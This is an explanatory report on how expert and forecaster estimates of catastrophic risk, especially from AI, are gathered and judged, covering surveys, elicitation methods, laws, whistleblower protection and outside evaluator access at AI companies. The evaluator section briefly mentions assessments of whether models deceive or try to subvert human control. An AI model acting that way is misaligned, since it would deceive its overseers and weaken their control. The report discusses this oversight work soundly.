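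The form of the question may also have raised the answers. Experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, of which catastrophe was the highest. Someone who had no idea what to expect and spread it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. The numbers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were unrelated and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the combined chance is lower, but asking the experts to estimate it would have been useful.

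AI Impacts also mentions a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that was about 50% larger than its own. Only 4% of the people invited replied, so the larger sample does little to solve the problem that people who reply may differ from those who don't.

### Can anyone use these numbers?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use the estimates at all, which goes further than saying they are too high. Insurers and astronomers can work from past events or physics, but extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no reliable theory. The estimates are therefore guesses, and in the tournament even the middle half of AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The essay's political argument is that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's word is not such a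 reason.

Forecasters sometimes defend their estimates by citing good track records, but the essay argues that a record on ordinary questions can't reveal whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. By the essay's calculation, each would have to make around a hundred million forecasts before a common type of score could show with confidence that the one without the 1% minimum is better.

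The essay's calculation overstates the difficulty because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. If they answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. A record on rare events is therefore possible in principle, and insurers have one. But the essay's conclusion still holds for extinction by AI, because nobody can assemble a thousand events that resemble it.

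The essay's claim that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates is weaker. Some rules impose an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so the essay argues that uncertain forecasters will choose the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or one in a million. The correct estimate is the average, about 0.34%. This is close to the top of the range because the 1% possibility contributes almost all of the average, not because the forecaster has exaggerated. The essay also leaves out reasons forecasters might estimate too low. It argues that the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions, which may be fair in politics but can't establish which way the estimates err.

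AI Impacts accepts that the numbers are rough but defends them on two grounds. First, a survey can refute the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if every individual guess is poor. Second, governments can't avoid guessing, since doing nothing is also a choice. A reader of the essay similarly argued that nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary if the risk can't be estimated.

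The numbers also matter less to some decisions than one might expect from the argument over them. Although the experts in the tournament thought extinction by AI eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked, at the end, to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. A funder adding a little money could therefore have followed either group, but a government's decision on whether to halt AI development might well depend on the difference between 3% and 0.38%, or between either and one in a million.

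Officials may also interpret the same estimate in opposite ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

### Forecasts of COVID-19

Pandemic forecasts, unlike extinction forecasts, can be checked against outcomes. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 other people in Britain to forecast four figures for the pandemic by the end of the year, including deaths in the United Kingdom. They published the results in 2021 as *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* The experts' median forecast was 30,000 deaths, and the laypeople's was 25,000. The official total was about 75,000.

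Participants also gave a range for each figure that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value. The experts' ranges contained it 44% of the time and the laypeople's only 12%. Both groups were far too confident, though the experts less so, and most participants underestimated the number of deaths.

The experts were all forecasting the same pandemic, so one unforeseen development, such as a large second wave in the autumn, could make nearly all of them wrong in the same direction. The result therefore shouldn't be treated as 140 separate cases of underestimation. There is also a selection effect, because researchers study forecasts of COVID-19 on account of the disaster it became. Forecasts of an outbreak that died out would probably look too high. The experts were also predicting the size of a catastrophe already under way, which is a different task from judging whether one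 will begin. The result is better evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow than that their estimates of unprecedented risks are too low.

### How far the estimates could be off

A survey can exaggerate how worried a field is even if the field isn't worried enough. Some published medians are probably higher than the typical researcher's own estimate because of who responds, most obviously in surveys of people who work on AI risk or attend events about it. Correcting for this would show more accurately what researchers believe, but not whether they are right.

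Forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it has, which is the only error about the risk itself that outcomes have revealed. This error suggests that the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% was too low by their own reasoning, perhaps by a factor of up to four. The format of the question could have inflated estimates by far more than that, but the very large effect was measured among members of the public, and its size among experts is unknown. The COVID-19 results are a reason to widen everyone's ranges, which for a very small probability mostly means allowing that it could be much larger.

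## Measures meant to make warnings and estimates more complete

Hazards that nobody has examined and evidence that a company doesn't publish each need their own remedy, because wider ranges on estimates help with neither. Some of these remedies are now law or company policy, but most are too new to have much of a record.

### Laws that require an assessment

The simplest way to make officials examine a neglected hazard is to order them to, as Congress did in December 2022 with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The original bill would have created an interagency committee to assess these risks, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final text, now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, gives the task to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They had a year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years. Each report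 must contain expert estimates of the combined catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years and a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones.

The two agencies asked RAND, an American research organisation, for an assessment. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. These are the Act's examples, with AI and synthetic biology representing "emerging technologies". The assessment is a useful survey of dangers that specialists already knew about, but it does not include a search for unfamiliar ones. The assessment came out about ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress.

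Willis and colleagues' list of tasks also leaves out the combined 30-year estimate. They give probabilities where the evidence is good, such as one supereruption in about 15,000 years and one 3 km asteroid impact in about 10 million years, which are chances of about 0.2% and 0.0003% over 30 years. For nuclear war, they report published estimates for this century ranging from negligible to over 80%, and they call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. A combined figure would therefore depend mostly on the hazards for which they had the least evidence.

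Willis and colleagues say they would have little confidence in any probability for a new or poorly understood risk, whatever its source, and argue that ranking hazards by such numbers would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could unfold and where someone could intervene. They also warn readers not to mistake low confidence in an estimate for a low probability.

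Phillips-Robins disagrees with this kind of reasoning, because officials who refuse to put a number on a risk still act as if they had one. A written estimate may still be wrong, but critics can challenge it. Congress had also asked for the combined figure without conditions, but for separate figures for each threat only where "reasonably feasible and credible".

A required assessment can also correct exaggeration. RAND's assessment did not class climate change as an existential risk, and a November 2024 post on the website of the think tank AEI praised RAND's work and highlighted that finding. Willis and colleagues put the chance of more than 4 °C of warming below 1%.

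The next report is due in December 2033, when the 2024 account of AI will be nine years old. Phillips-Robins proposed that the president order every relevant agency to send the White House an annual plan with expert estimates of each threat and proposals for reducing it. But Phillips-Robins notes that an existing order requiring agencies to hold yearly meetings on their priorities has become "rote" and has little practical effect. An agency could easily meet the new requirement by copying last year's plan. Different schedules for different hazards might work better than either schedule, since ten years is too long for AI and one year is probably too short for supervolcanoes.

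### Scoring experts before counting their answers

An ordinary survey weights careful and overconfident experts equally. Structured expert elicitation is meant to tell them apart. In the best-known version, the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", experts first answer questions from their own field to which the organisers know the answers. For each question, they give a low figure, which they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure, which they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

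These three figures divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers count how often it actually fell in each band. If N is the number of questions, sᵢ the observed share in a band and pᵢ the expected share, they calculate

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and convert the result into a score using a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The score is roughly the chance that an expert whose ranges were sound would do at least this badly through bad luck. With 20 questions, it works out like this:

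| | Truth below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Experts could get a good score by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers multiply that score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges. The product is the expert's weight, and anyone whose first score is below a cutoff gets no weight. If experts A and B give equally narrow ranges, A counts over 4,000 times as much as B on the question the organisers want answered.

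Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 earlier studies. They set the weights using some of the questions with known answers and checked them on the rest. The weighted answers outperformed a simple average in most of the studies. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but holding back some of the questions is a fair test. Researchers have also applied the method to a problem the IPCC could not solve in 2007. In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the judgements of 22 ice-sheet specialists, and the 90% range for sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions extended beyond 2 m.

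Willis and colleagues think such methods would probably fall short for very new risks, and the way experts are scored supports this view. The scoring checks only whether the truth falls outside an expert's range about as often as it should. Two experts with the same range get the same score even if one sees a 1 in 100 chance of something far worse and the other sees a 1 in 100,000 chance. The questions with known answers are also about ordinary quantities. An epidemiologist who is good at estimating last winter's influenza cases may have no special insight into an engineered virus.

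The scoring also cannot make experts reveal their private estimates. An expert who is afraid of sounding alarmist can answer the test questions honestly and then lower the one answer that nobody can check. Organisers usually reduce the temptation by publishing the experts' names without showing who gave which answer. Elicitation is therefore a good remedy for overconfidence about things like ice sheets, where experts have relevant experience, but a much weaker one for overconfidence about extinction.

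### One group to imagine, another to estimate

No panel can estimate a catastrophe that nobody has thought of, so *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a process for imagining AI disasters and estimating their risk. It sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would shrink the last group by writing detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how often each scenario might occur and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process indefinitely.

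The underlying model is a common one in insurance. Let N(t) be the number of disasters in a period t and Zᵢ the loss from each one. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t).

If a disaster happens once every 500 years on average and costs $50 billion each time, it adds $100 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst who uses only past losses leaves it out of the estimate until it happens. Carpenter and colleagues call this the "Lucretius problem". The flood-plain residents in Tennessee made this mistake when they treated the last flood as the worst possible one.

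Separating the people who develop disaster scenarios from the underwriters who weigh them is meant to prevent exaggeration, because someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable is badly placed to judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism as well as complacency, since underwriters can give an implausible scenario a very low weight.

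Their precedent is a scenario that the US government sent to insurers in 2024. A car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, with the wind blowing from the south-west at 5–10 miles per hour. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' claims.

The precedent covers only the easier half of the job, because the part of the request that Carpenter and colleagues quote is about what the attack would cost, not how likely it is. Underwriters can work out the cost from the value of the buildings, but they have no comparable data on how often an AI system might help someone build a weapon. Estimating the chance of one detailed story would also make the danger look far too small. If the story contains five unrelated details, each with a one-in-two chance, it is only a thirty-second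 as likely as the general kind of event it illustrates. Underwriters would instead have to estimate the chance of any radioactive bomb in any city.

The case for the proposal rests on a mathematical model in which the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. That standard is easy to beat for unprecedented disasters, which have no past events to rely on. A trial could compare separate groups' estimates of the same hazards with those of ordinary panels, though with so few catastrophes it would be hard to tell whose estimates were better.

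### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting reports of dangerous incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead. Its analysts can call the sender for details before removing the name from the report. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

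NASA has received well over a million reports, so people evidently will describe their own mistakes if they trust the system. The number of accidents this reporting has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since a rise in reports may mean only that more people have noticed it.

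Nobody can check an anonymous warning, which is its main problem. The telephone call partly solves this by letting NASA question the reporter, whose identity the public and the regulator never learn. The experiments in which anonymity made people more willing to warn did not include such a call. The system also depends on near misses, which are common in aviation. An expert who argues that some future technology might kill millions has no incident to report.

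### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies a similar idea to AI. Companies that train the most advanced models may not punish employees who assess or manage serious safety risks if those employees report a danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the problem they reported. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

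The law's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. That is far below a global catastrophe, so a warning about one is unlikely to be excluded because of the size of the danger, but it might be excluded because the danger is improbable. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger", and a court could decide that a 1% chance of an enormous disaster is not substantial, or that a general argument about future models is not specific. The law may therefore offer the least certain protection to people who warn of something unlikely, who are also the most afraid of blame.

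The law also can't protect anyone from ridicule or from other companies that quietly decline to hire them. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, which should give some idea of whether employees use the law.

### What outside evaluators may publish

AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own systems, so an outside estimate depends on what they let evaluators see and publish. In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic began giving employee-like access to six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto, Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according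 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic could veto the whole of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. It had less power over METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it could redact any non-public information. There, it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, in order to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

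Access probably explains the contrast more than the terms do. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's internal risk report, while the November team saw extensive internal data. A company will want to redact more when evaluators see more, so better access can make a verdict better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

The November work nevertheless revealed a difference between Anthropic's private and public estimates. In August, the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its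 central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers did not learn how uncertain the estimate was, much as when the IPCC's authors agreed on a range.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low and considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

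OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms.

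| Evaluator and company | What the company may block or redact | What the evaluator may disclose about this |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, review of 20 October | Anything, including the whole review | That the company had these powers and redacted nothing |
| METR at Anthropic, assessment of 5 November | Any non-public information | Whether redactions affected important findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
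| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. The principles it released in September include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a general conclusion about risk, which the company can't fix and might prefer to release when it will get less attention.

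Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he thinks the assessors are good choices and is glad the programme exists. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

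The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most, since a company's newest and most capable systems are often ones it hasn't released. If Transluce found a serious problem in such a model, it couldn't tell the public, but it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will get an unredacted report. The people with the power to act would then know, as some officials did when Szilard kept his neutron results secret. Unlike those officials, the committee belongs to the organisation under assessment.

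### False alarms and dangerous details

Making it easier to warn will produce more mistaken warnings as well as more correct ones. Suppose employees across an industry have 1,000 private worries, of which 10 concern real dangers. At first they report 30% of the real dangers and 5% of the rest. After a new law protects them, they report 80% and 20%:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
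| Real dangers reported | 3 | 8 |
| Mistaken reports | about 50 | 198 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 6% | 4% |

Investigators now have to check about 150 extra reports to find five more real dangers. The extra checks are worthwhile if each takes a week and one of the five dangers could kill thousands of people. But if the press covered every report, the public would see 198 false alarms and might stop listening. Confidential channels such as NASA's and the attorney general's are therefore better than press conferences for reporting weak evidence.

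Some details should also stay unpublished because they could be misused. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament kept pathogens out of its debates for this reason, and Anthropic gives possible misuse and commercial sensitivity as its two reasons for not publishing everything. Readers can't easily tell which reason explains a particular redaction, and both may apply to information that could help rival developers.

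Under SB 53, developers may redact the safety documents they have to publish, for reasons that include trade secrets and public safety. They must describe and justify what they removed as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later check whether a company had removed instructions for making a weapon or an estimate that would embarrass it. The same rule would suit evaluators' reports, and a government body with no stake in the company should hold the unredacted copy. The rule would do little for people who need the information before an investigation.
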